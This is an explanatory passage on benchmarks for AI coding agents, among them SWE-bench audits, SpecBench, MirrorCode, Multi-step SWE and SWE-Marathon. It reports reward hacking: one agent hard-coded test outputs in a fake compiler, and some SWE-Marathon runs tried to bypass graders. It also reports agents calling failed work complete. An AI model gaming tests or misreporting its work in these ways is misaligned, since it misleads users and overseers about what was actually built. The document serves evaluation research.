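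Power cuts and officers directing traffic are too rare for a test to rely on them happening by chance, so the tester would stage them on a closed course, with layouts that neither the company nor a comparison group of local drivers had seen. California's new rules could provide two more pass marks. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave an area within two minutes.

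Waymo could not pass this test in late November 2026, because its driverless cars were not using freeways. It is harder to say how far its software falls short on ordinary streets, but Waymo told Markey that it keeps figures on requests for remote help by city, time of day and mileage. Publishing them, along with the share of answers that changed what a car did, would show how much of the driving still depends on people. To judge the rest, outsiders would also need to know how many trips the cars refused or rerouted, how many ended in a rescue, and how many stopped school buses and closed lanes the cars handled correctly.

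## Coding: why large software is a harder test than puzzle problems

Most coding tests have given AI much smaller jobs than the ones programmers do, whereas researchers can judge a driverless car on the same streets that people drive. Marcus and Davis asked for more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, but a programming contest problem usually takes fewer than 100.

Large software differs from a contest problem in more than length. A contest problem states exactly what the program receives and what it must produce. A computer checks the answer against a fixed list of cases, and nobody needs the code afterwards. A medical clinic that wants a booking system gives the programmer a much less complete description. The manager asks for appointment reminders but doesn't mention cancelled appointments, patients who share a phone or a doctor who works at two sites. The programmer has to notice these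 gaps and ask about them.

The parts of a large program also affect each other. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred parts in 4,950, so the number of places where a fault can occur grows much faster than the number of parts. A year later the clinic may want online payments, and whoever adds them must change the existing code without breaking it. Some faults will appear only when receptionists enter things the programmer never expected.

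### From single functions to real projects

Problems in early coding benchmarks required a single function, a short piece of code that does one job. HumanEval, from 2021, has 164 such problems with solutions of 5 to 50 lines, according to a comparison in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). ClassEval, from 2023, required groups of related functions totalling 50 to 200 lines.

SWE-bench, also from 2023, tests AI on changes to existing software. Each problem comes from a resolved fault report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI gets the text of the report or request and the project's code from before the change, and has to write the change itself. It passes only if its change satisfies two sets of tests that it can't see, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One set fails on the old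 code and should pass after a correct change. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

Many of the original SWE-bench problems had vague descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three people checking each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then routinely quoted scores on it when they released new models. Benchmarks that require writing whole programs, such as MirrorCode, came later.

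### Two audits of SWE-bench

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, so it had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covers a single bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once and the tests check all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

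The 59.4% applies only to a sample of difficult problems, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, an honest score could not exceed about 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Some models already knew details of the problems, because the problems come from public code that many companies use for training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't name, and the model's written reasoning included details from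 the software's release notes.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but later withdrew that recommendation. The pass rate of leading models on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, which automatically flagged suspicious tasks for two reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher classed 200 tasks (27%) as broken, and teams of five engineers classed 249 (34%) that way.

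These counts make the 80.3% hard to interpret. It corresponds to about 587 passed tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of faults and 482 by the higher one. At least 56 of the passes, and perhaps more than 100, were on broken tasks. Some of those tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete solutions. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

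### Would the people in charge accept the code?

Even fair tests check only part of what programmers want from a change. In open-source software, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers accept or reject it. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 pull requests written by AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them which were which.

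The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

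The human figure is imprecise, since it represents about 32 acceptances out of 47, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 80%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. If the human figure varies across that range, the adjusted score for the model at 50% could be anywhere from 43% to 63%.

Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the original problem, even though they passed every test. The jobs were also small. The human fixes changed an average of about 17 lines, so the study gives little evidence of how the same models would handle a 10,000-line program.

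The comparison also put the AI at a disadvantage, because each model had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments from a maintainer. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. But the study was lenient in another way, since the maintainers ignored the lack of new tests in the AI changes. A fairer study would let both humans and AI revise, then compare how long each took to produce an acceptable change and how much of the maintainers' time each used.

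The five models in the study date from mid-2024 to September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. FrontierCode, a benchmark that the AI coding company Cognition published in June 2026, applies a similar standard to later models. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its tasks and grading rules, spending more than 40 hours on each task, according to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026). The rules separate faults that would block a merge from less serious problems with style and readability.

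On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Code Mala Tang, in *Why FrontierCode Reveals Top AI Models Fail at Real-World Code Mergeability*, contrasts these scores with about 70% for the same models on SWE-bench, and attributes the difference to the stricter standard. But the tasks are also harder. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) uses the top score to claim that 86.6% of AI pull requests fail, which is misleading because the score covers only the hardest tasks. The scores show that mid-2026 models still struggled to produce acceptable code for difficult changes, but not how often maintainers would reject ordinary ones, or whether newer models have improved on METR's figure of about half.

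### When the tests are the target

Nobody can read every line of a very large program, so developers rely heavily on automated tests. That creates an opportunity for reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting how the work is graded instead of doing the work. Researchers at the company Weco AI published SpecBench in May 2026 to measure this on programs of realistic size.

It has 30 tasks, ranging from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The AI gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. After it finishes, Zhao and colleagues run held-out tests, which the AI has never seen and which combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group the results and filter them, while a held-out test asks for all three in one query. The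 measure is:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The agents, AI systems that can edit files and run programs, passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap grew with program size, by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, according to the paper's abstract. The detailed analysis gives 27 points for the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, so a typical run may not follow the same slope. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so some small programs are difficult and some large ones divide neatly into simple parts.

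The worst case involved an agent that was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent put the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table, and its own "compiler" retrieved them. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it chose the lookup table.

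Such tricks were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database, for example, passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, though they say it isn't deliberate. That label is too strong here, because the held-out tests are more complex as well as hidden. An honest programmer who struggled to make features work together would also score lower on them. The gap between the two scores is better evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of large programs than that AI agents cheat.

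Showing the agents more tests did not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added combined features to the visible tests, the gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler rose by 25 points. A reference program passes every test in each task, so a perfect score is possible, but that doesn't establish what a human programmer would score with the same specification and visible tests.

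### How small errors add up

Large programs would be harder to get right even if every part were easy. Suppose the clinic's booking system takes 100 steps to build, the AI gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the program. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The AI would therefore complete the system only 37% of the time. The table shows how quickly this changes with the number of steps.

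| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The first two rows differ little on a ten-step problem, where the AI succeeds 90% and 99% of the time, but over 100 steps the figures are 37% and 90%. Short problems therefore hide differences in reliability that matter a great deal in large software. By the same arithmetic, an AI that makes a mistake in one line out of 10,000 would have about a 37% chance of writing 10,000 lines without a bug.

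But real programming steps are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. It is higher when the AI finds and fixes its own mistakes. If it fixes nine out of ten, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

It is lower when an early choice makes later work harder. For example, the AI might store appointment times without a time zone. The code works for one site and passes its tests, but the reminders, calendar and staff rota then depend on it. Each becomes harder to get right when the clinic opens a site abroad.

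Failures can also cluster. An AI might complete every step in 99 projects out of 100 and fail every step in the last one, perhaps because it uses an unfamiliar programming language. Its success rate per step would still be 99%, but it would complete 99% of projects instead of 37%.

### Are long tasks harder than their parts predict?

A low success rate on long tasks might reflect only this arithmetic. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposes a way to find out. Researchers divide a long task into stages and measure how often an AI completes each stage when all earlier stages have been done correctly. Multiplying those rates gives the expected success rate for the whole task. They then compare this with the same AI's success rate when it attempts the task from beginning to end.

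Their example is a job with four repairs. If the AI succeeds at each repair 80% of the time, it should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8^4). Suppose it actually does so only 10% of the time. The paper defines the "horizon residual" as the natural logarithm of the expected rate divided by the observed one:

ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 1.41

A residual of zero means the stages fully predict the result. A positive residual means the AI did worse than predicted, and a negative one means it did better, perhaps because it recovered from mistakes. The residual doesn't identify the cause, but researchers could test one possibility by clearing the AI's record of its earlier work partway through and seeing whether the shortfall shrinks.

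The best evidence that Peng and colleagues cite for a real shortfall comes from ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 faults arranged in 100 chains. AI systems fixed 58.9% of the faults when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Both figures are success rates for single faults, so compounding along a chain can't alone explain the drop. In 318 of 663 failures later in a chain, the same system had solved the same problem from correct code.

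SWE-Milestone, another benchmark, shows a larger drop. AI systems scored about 80% or higher when they started each stage from a clean copy of the project, but the best score was 38% when they worked continuously. Some of that drop may arise because clean starts can reveal how to divide up the work and may give an AI more computing time in total.

Long tasks therefore seem harder than you would predict from their parts, at least when an AI has to build on its own flawed code. Peng and colleagues found no study that carried out their whole procedure, so nobody yet knows how large the effect is in general. Human programmers also struggle with bad code, whether their own or their colleagues', so a fair comparison would need to measure how much their success falls in the same conditions.

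### Time horizons as a measure of reliability

METR uses a "time horizon" to describe how an AI's success changes with the length of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the average time of those who succeed. For the rest it uses estimates or times from its own checks.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
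3. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it reaches 80%.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. The values below are from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026, reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Brackets show 95% intervals.

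| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Opus 4.6 fails half the time on tasks that involve 12 hours of work. It succeeds four times out of five only when tasks take little more than an hour. If a project consisted of ten of these shorter tasks, failures were independent and the AI couldn't repair them, it would complete the project about 11% of the time.

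METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The published values still allow a rough extrapolation. METR's curve is a straight line when plotted as the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of task length. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50%, 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%, so reaching 99% means going ln(99) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 3.31 times as far along the line as reaching 80%. For Opus 4.6, going from 50% to 80% divides the horizon by about 10.3. Going to 99% would therefore divide it by:

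10.3^3.31 ≈ 2,250

12 hours ÷ 2,250 ≈ 19 seconds

This is far outside the range METR's tasks can test, so the 19-second figure is not a measurement. It still shows that a long 50% horizon implies little about dependable work.

A 50% success rate can be an average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would help only with the last group.

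### Limits of the horizons

METR's horizon estimates depend on which tasks it includes. When it enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5 (METR, 2026). Its estimate of how long horizons have taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Since May, METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

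The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in time horizons in earlier years may reflect models passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

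METR's tasks are also cleaner than most programming work, because they are self-contained and a computer can mark them. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or contractor, since somebody who already knew the project would often be faster. In the merge study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes on SWE-bench problems when automated tests decided the result, but only about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both numbers are rough because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the large difference between them a firm result.

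*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest measurements. The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI systems continued to improve rapidly on some tasks but remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

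The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than benchmarks suggest. He also says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

Evidence from real work deserves more weight than another benchmark, but Newman's warning about self-polluting tests also applies to this evidence, because employees are likely to give a better AI harder jobs. A company could check for this by giving each new model the same private set of past jobs and having the same engineers judge the results.

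## Coding: tests that ask for whole programs and long maintenance

A test of whether AI can build a whole program needs an exact specification of what the program should do. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark of 25 programs, provides one by having an AI rebuild existing software. The programs include Unix utilities, programming-language interpreters, and tools for cryptography, data compression and bioinformatics. Rein (2026) announced in April, in *MirrorCode*, that METR had funded and co-developed the benchmark.

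### How MirrorCode works

Each task follows the same steps:

1. The AI receives the program's documentation, some of the test cases and a copy of the original that it can run but not read. It has no internet access.
2. It runs the original on any input it chooses and observes the output. With a calendar program, for example, it could request February 1900 to find out how the original treats leap years.
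3. It writes its own version in an assigned programming language. It can check this version against the visible tests as often as it likes.
4. The testers' software copies the finished code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original, then runs hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, the AI has never seen 34% of them.
5. The AI passes only if its program produces exactly the same output as the original on every test, including error messages.

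The held-out tests prevent the lookup-table trick that one agent used in SpecBench. Removing the original program stops the AI from submitting a program that secretly runs it. Epoch AI also instructed agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current version of the test software.

ProgramBench applies the same idea to 200 programs, including the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. It hides all its tests, so the AI has to work out which behaviour to check. According to *SpecFirst* (2026), those tests cover about 80% of the lines of code on average. A rebuilt program could therefore pass every test and still contain faults that no test reaches.

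### The gotree case

Epoch's main example is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so the AI was roughly 6 to 49 times faster.

The human figure is a guess, but even the low end of the range is much longer than 14 hours.

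The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. So under the 100% rule, Epoch's main example of what AI can do doesn't count as a solved task. Epoch calls the result near-perfect, and most users of gotree would probably agree. But the 99.95% pass rate isn't an estimate of how often the program would work correctly in a laboratory, because the tests aren't a random sample of what biologists do with gotree, and the AI could see many of them while it worked.

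Gotree is also longer than the program Marcus and Davis asked for, but their task provides no working copy to consult.

### Two sets of MirrorCode scores

When Epoch launched the full benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the best score, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Models that failed to rebuild a program still typically passed at least 90% of its tests, but none of the models completed any of the largest programs. Progress had been fast. Import AI (2026) quotes the developers as saying that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

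Those scores come from the MirrorCode paper. Epoch warns that they are not directly comparable with the scores on its regularly updated leaderboard, which uses different conditions. A token in the table is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes.

| Condition | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages for the new version | Six for small and medium programs | Two per program, usually Go and Ada |
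| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except for large programs | 10 billion |
| Time per attempt | No limit | 7 days |

Leaving out the small programs makes a large difference. If each program counts equally, Opus 4.7's 56% is equivalent to rebuilding 14 of the 25 programs. If those included all ten small programs, it managed the equivalent of only four of the other 15, or 27%. A newer model that scores 40% on the leaderboard could therefore be considerably better than Opus 4.7, even though 40% is lower than 56%.

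The leaderboard's seven-day time limit also matters, because it would have stopped an AI run on one of the largest tasks that took 19 days and cost $2,600. In early September 2026 Epoch still described MirrorCode as "not fully solved", but the finding that every model failed on the largest programs dates from June and may no longer hold.

### Memory and exact specifications

The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch checked for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. It concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

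A model that has memorized gotree's Go code can't simply copy it when the task requires Ada, a much less common language. It could still reuse the way the original divides up the work, which is a large part of designing a program. Epoch keeps three of the 25 programs private, which makes it harder for developers to train on those tasks, but these programs are also open source, so a model may have been trained on their code.

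A more basic difference from ordinary development is that the AI in MirrorCode can settle every question about what the program should do by running the original. It doesn't have to rely on someone like the clinic manager, who forgot to mention cancelled appointments. It also doesn't have to decide which features are worth building, or change the program a year later when somebody's needs change.

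A reader of Epoch's newsletter objected that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little overall structure, so the work breaks into small pieces that suit AI. Gotree partly fits this description, since it has 16,000 lines for 40 commands, or about 400 lines each. Interpreters fit it less well, because the features of a programming language have to work together.

The exact specification makes MirrorCode harder in one respect. A programmer building a new tool can word an error message in many acceptable ways, but a MirrorCode solution must match the original program's wording to pass.

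### Building on one's own code

A MirrorCode task ends when the program works. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark published in November, tests how an AI handles a series of requests. Its 69 tasks are divided into 574 steps, with 5 to 15 per task. Each step is a substantial job with a limit of two to four hours, and the AI starts it from whatever code it left at the end of the previous step.

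In one task, the AI writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then updates it to each later version up to 5.5. Some updates change earlier behaviour, as when Lua 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers. Everything that an update doesn't change must keep working, and most of the hidden tests check this. Other tasks involve adding features, moving old software to newer frameworks or making code run faster.

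An AI solves a task only if it passes every step in full. The researchers ran nine models four times on each task. The table shows the top five.

| Model | Whole tasks solved (95% interval) | Solved at least once in four attempts | Single steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% (11.6% to 25.7%) | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% (9.8% to 26.1%) | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% (5.8% to 15.2%) | 27.5% | 40.1% |
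| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% (5.1% to 15.9%) | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% (2.9% to 12.0%) | 15.9% | 36.7% |

Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not solved by any of the nine models. Upgrades through successive versions, like the Lua task, were the hardest kind of task, and Opus 5.5 solved only 8.8% of them. The models are recent, but they don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which already appear in other rankings.

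If the steps were independent, a model that passed 56.8% of them would complete an eight-step task about 1% of the time (0.568^8). Opus 5.5 did far better because its successes and failures clustered. Across all nine models, 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step succeeded, compared with 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

This pattern may arise because bad code from one step ruins the next, or because some tasks are hard from beginning to end. Zeng and colleagues can't yet separate the two causes because they haven't measured how the models do when each step starts from correct code. They plan to make that comparison, which Peng and colleagues' horizon residual is based on.

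Many runs also failed before much maintenance had begun. In the first fifth of a task, only 54.7% of Opus 5.5's runs had passed every step so far. The first step can be very large when the AI starts with an empty folder. For an interpreter of the language PHP, the reference solution to the first step has about 37,000 lines. A person given four hours would have to write more than 150 lines a minute to produce that much code. The low scores therefore don't show that these models are worse than human programmers working under the same limits.

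### Stopping too early

Few of the failures in Multi-step SWE seem to be due to lack of time, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent said in its final report that the work was complete and mentioned no problems. In another 26%, the agent listed specific faults or missing features in the report but had stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left.

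A common reason was that the agents relied on tests that reflected their own misunderstandings. In one run, Fable 5.1 wrote software for laying out web pages that passed every public test but miscalculated the size of some elements. Only two public tests covered that feature, compared with 22 hidden tests. Successful runs more often compared their output with an independent program. On a task involving internet encryption, for example, Opus 5.5 found and built an existing set of conformance tests, then fixed the bugs they revealed.

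A model's claim that it has finished therefore gives a customer only limited assurance. When Opus 5.5 reported a step as complete and named no shortcomings, the step still failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% for all its steps, so its reports are somewhat informative. For Grok 4.7, the two figures were 82% and 86%.

### SlopCodeBench and code that gets messier

Two programs can pass the same tests even if one is much harder to extend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 problems designed to expose this difference. Each problem has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, with 196 in all. At each checkpoint, the AI receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation.

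In one problem, the AI builds a code search tool that at first only has to search Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An AI that built its first version entirely around Python has to rewrite much of it later. The specification describes only what the tool should do, so the AI chooses the internal design. The AI sees examples but none of the tests.

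The researchers count success in three ways:

- "Core" means that the code passes the tests of the main features at that checkpoint.
- "Isolated" means that it passes every test of what is new at that checkpoint.
- "Strict" means that it also passes all the tests from earlier checkpoints.

In the original study of 15 models, GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, passing 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%), and no model completed a whole problem. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, as of 21 November 2026, GPT-6 Astra has the best strict score, with 32 checkpoints passed (16.3%), but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol has the best isolated score, 32.1%.

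Under strict scoring, one uncorrected mistake at the second checkpoint makes the AI fail every later one. Some failures may be unfair, as in SWE-bench, because the AI has to infer certain rules, such as the order in which to list several matches, from a single example. Orlanski and colleagues reviewed every problem to confirm that it was solvable in principle, but their review doesn't show how often a good programmer would guess these rules correctly.

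To measure messiness, they calculate "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has two functions with 5 paths and 25 lines each, and a third with 20 paths and 100 lines. The two smaller functions each have a mass of 5 × √25 = 25, and the third has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. Only the third has more than ten paths, so erosion is 200 ÷ 250 = 0.8. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns.

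Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The AI code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Human code also got messier over time, but less often and more slowly. Telling the AI to write clean code made its initial code better but did not slow the decline.

The comparison with human code is already somewhat out of date. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity in its best run is 0.158, about half of GPT-5.5's 0.319, although its erosion is slightly higher. It is also unclear how much erosion matters over so few checkpoints. GPT-6 Sol produced the most eroded code of the 34 runs on the leaderboard but had the second-highest strict score. Messy structure may cause problems only after many more changes than SlopCodeBench includes.

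### SWE-CI and broken features

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers longer histories, but the AI starts from code that people wrote. The benchmark uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 real Python projects. On average, the two versions in a pair are 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart. The AI has up to 20 rounds to turn the older version into one that passes the newer version's tests. In each round, one AI agent looks at the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a second agent tries to meet them.

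The score for a round measures progress towards the target. If the old version passes 50 tests and the target version passes 100, code that passes 60 has gained a fifth of the additional passes and scores 0.2, while code that passes only 40 has lost a fifth of the original passes and scores −0.2. The researchers average the rounds into an "EvoScore", which can give later rounds more weight, on the theory that well-designed code stays easy to change. This measures design only indirectly, because a model with well-designed code could still score badly if it makes slow progress on difficult features.

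The count of regressions is easier to interpret. A regression is a change that makes a previously passing test fail. Of the 20 models tested, only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided regressions entirely in more than half of their tasks. Most models did so in fewer than a quarter. This standard would be hard even for a careful worker to meet, because a 3.4% chance of a regression in each of 20 independent rounds would leave only half of the tasks without one.

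The Claude Opus models also had the highest EvoScores, and newer models consistently beat older ones from the same company. The models tested include GLM-5, which GLM-5.3 has since replaced, so the results probably understate what current systems can do.

Chen and colleagues also compared AI code with human code on problems the AI had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than people on a measure of surface style, such as naming and line length. All 20 did worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. This agrees with the SlopCodeBench finding, although both studies scored the code with formulas rather than by timing programmers as they tried to change it.

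### Very large single jobs

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 20 tasks that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to rewrite Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, in a different language and pass about 3,600 tests. Another is to build a working copy of the chat service Slack. For some of these product copies, an AI agent also operates the finished software with a screen and mouse. The final score is the lower of the agent's assessment and the automated test result, so a program with a broken interface fails even if its underlying code works.

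The researchers ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each of 20 jobs, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which newer ones have since overtaken, so 30% isn't a current limit. The figure is also imprecise, because each combination's 100 runs covered only those 20 jobs.

In 13.8% of runs, or about 180, the agents tried to exploit the test, which is known as reward hacking. The researchers had an AI judge read the record of every run and rate how suspicious it was, from merely probing the grading system to submitting work that contained a deliberate bypass. The 13.8% includes failed attempts, so it doesn't mean that 13.8% of the passes were false. This shows that a large coding test without strong defences could easily overstate what AI has built.

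*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on 115 real upgrades from 17 open-source software projects. In a typical upgrade, the human developers changed 3,700 lines across 51 files. The AI receives the old version and a detailed list of about five new features, and has two hours to add them all.

Opus 4.7 did best among 13 models, fully completing 39.1% of the upgrades. When partly completed upgrades are counted too, it completed an average of 69% of what was requested, with harder features given more weight.

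That 39.1% isn't directly comparable to the 8.8% that the newer Opus 5.5 scored on version upgrades in Multi-step SWE. A RoadmapBench task is a single upgrade to working code that people wrote, while Multi-step SWE requires the AI to write the first version and then upgrade it several times. If upgrades were independent, a model that succeeded at each one 39.1% of the time would complete five in a row only about 1% of the time.

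### Why the scores differ so much

Differences between models explain only part of the spread, because a single model's scores also vary widely. The next table gives results for Opus 4.7 alone, though the agent software differed between the tests.

| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| RoadmapBench | Weighted share of features completed | 69% |
| SlopCodeBench | Core tests at one checkpoint | 66% |
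| MirrorCode (paper) | Every test of a whole program | 56% |
| RoadmapBench | Every feature in an upgrade | 39% |
| SlopCodeBench | Every test of what is new at a checkpoint | 21% |
| SlopCodeBench | Every test from that checkpoint and all earlier ones | 8% |

The three SlopCodeBench rows describe the same code. Changing the pass rule alone moves the score from 66% to 8%.

MirrorCode's score is high even though its pass rule is among the strictest. In MirrorCode, the AI can check its work against the running original program and most of the tests, while in SlopCodeBench it has only a written description and a few examples. This suggests that current models are much better at matching behaviour they can observe than at working out what a specification implies. This is an inference, because the programs also differ in other ways and nobody has tried the same programs under both conditions.

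Time limits also differ. RoadmapBench stops an agent after two hours and SWE-Marathon after two to ten hours, while the MirrorCode paper set no limit. More time might not help, because agents in Multi-step SWE often stopped early.

Adding code quality to the pass rule can change which model comes first. Senior SWE-Bench grades code on whether it works and on whether it is also well designed, which an AI judge helps to assess. Ehrenberg (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that in July 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest score for function, 56.8%, but only 15.9% of its attempts met both standards. Claude Fable 5 scored 46.5% for function and 29.1% for both. A company that expects to maintain the code for years would therefore prefer Claude Fable 5, although GPT-5.5 would suit one that needs a script for an afternoon.

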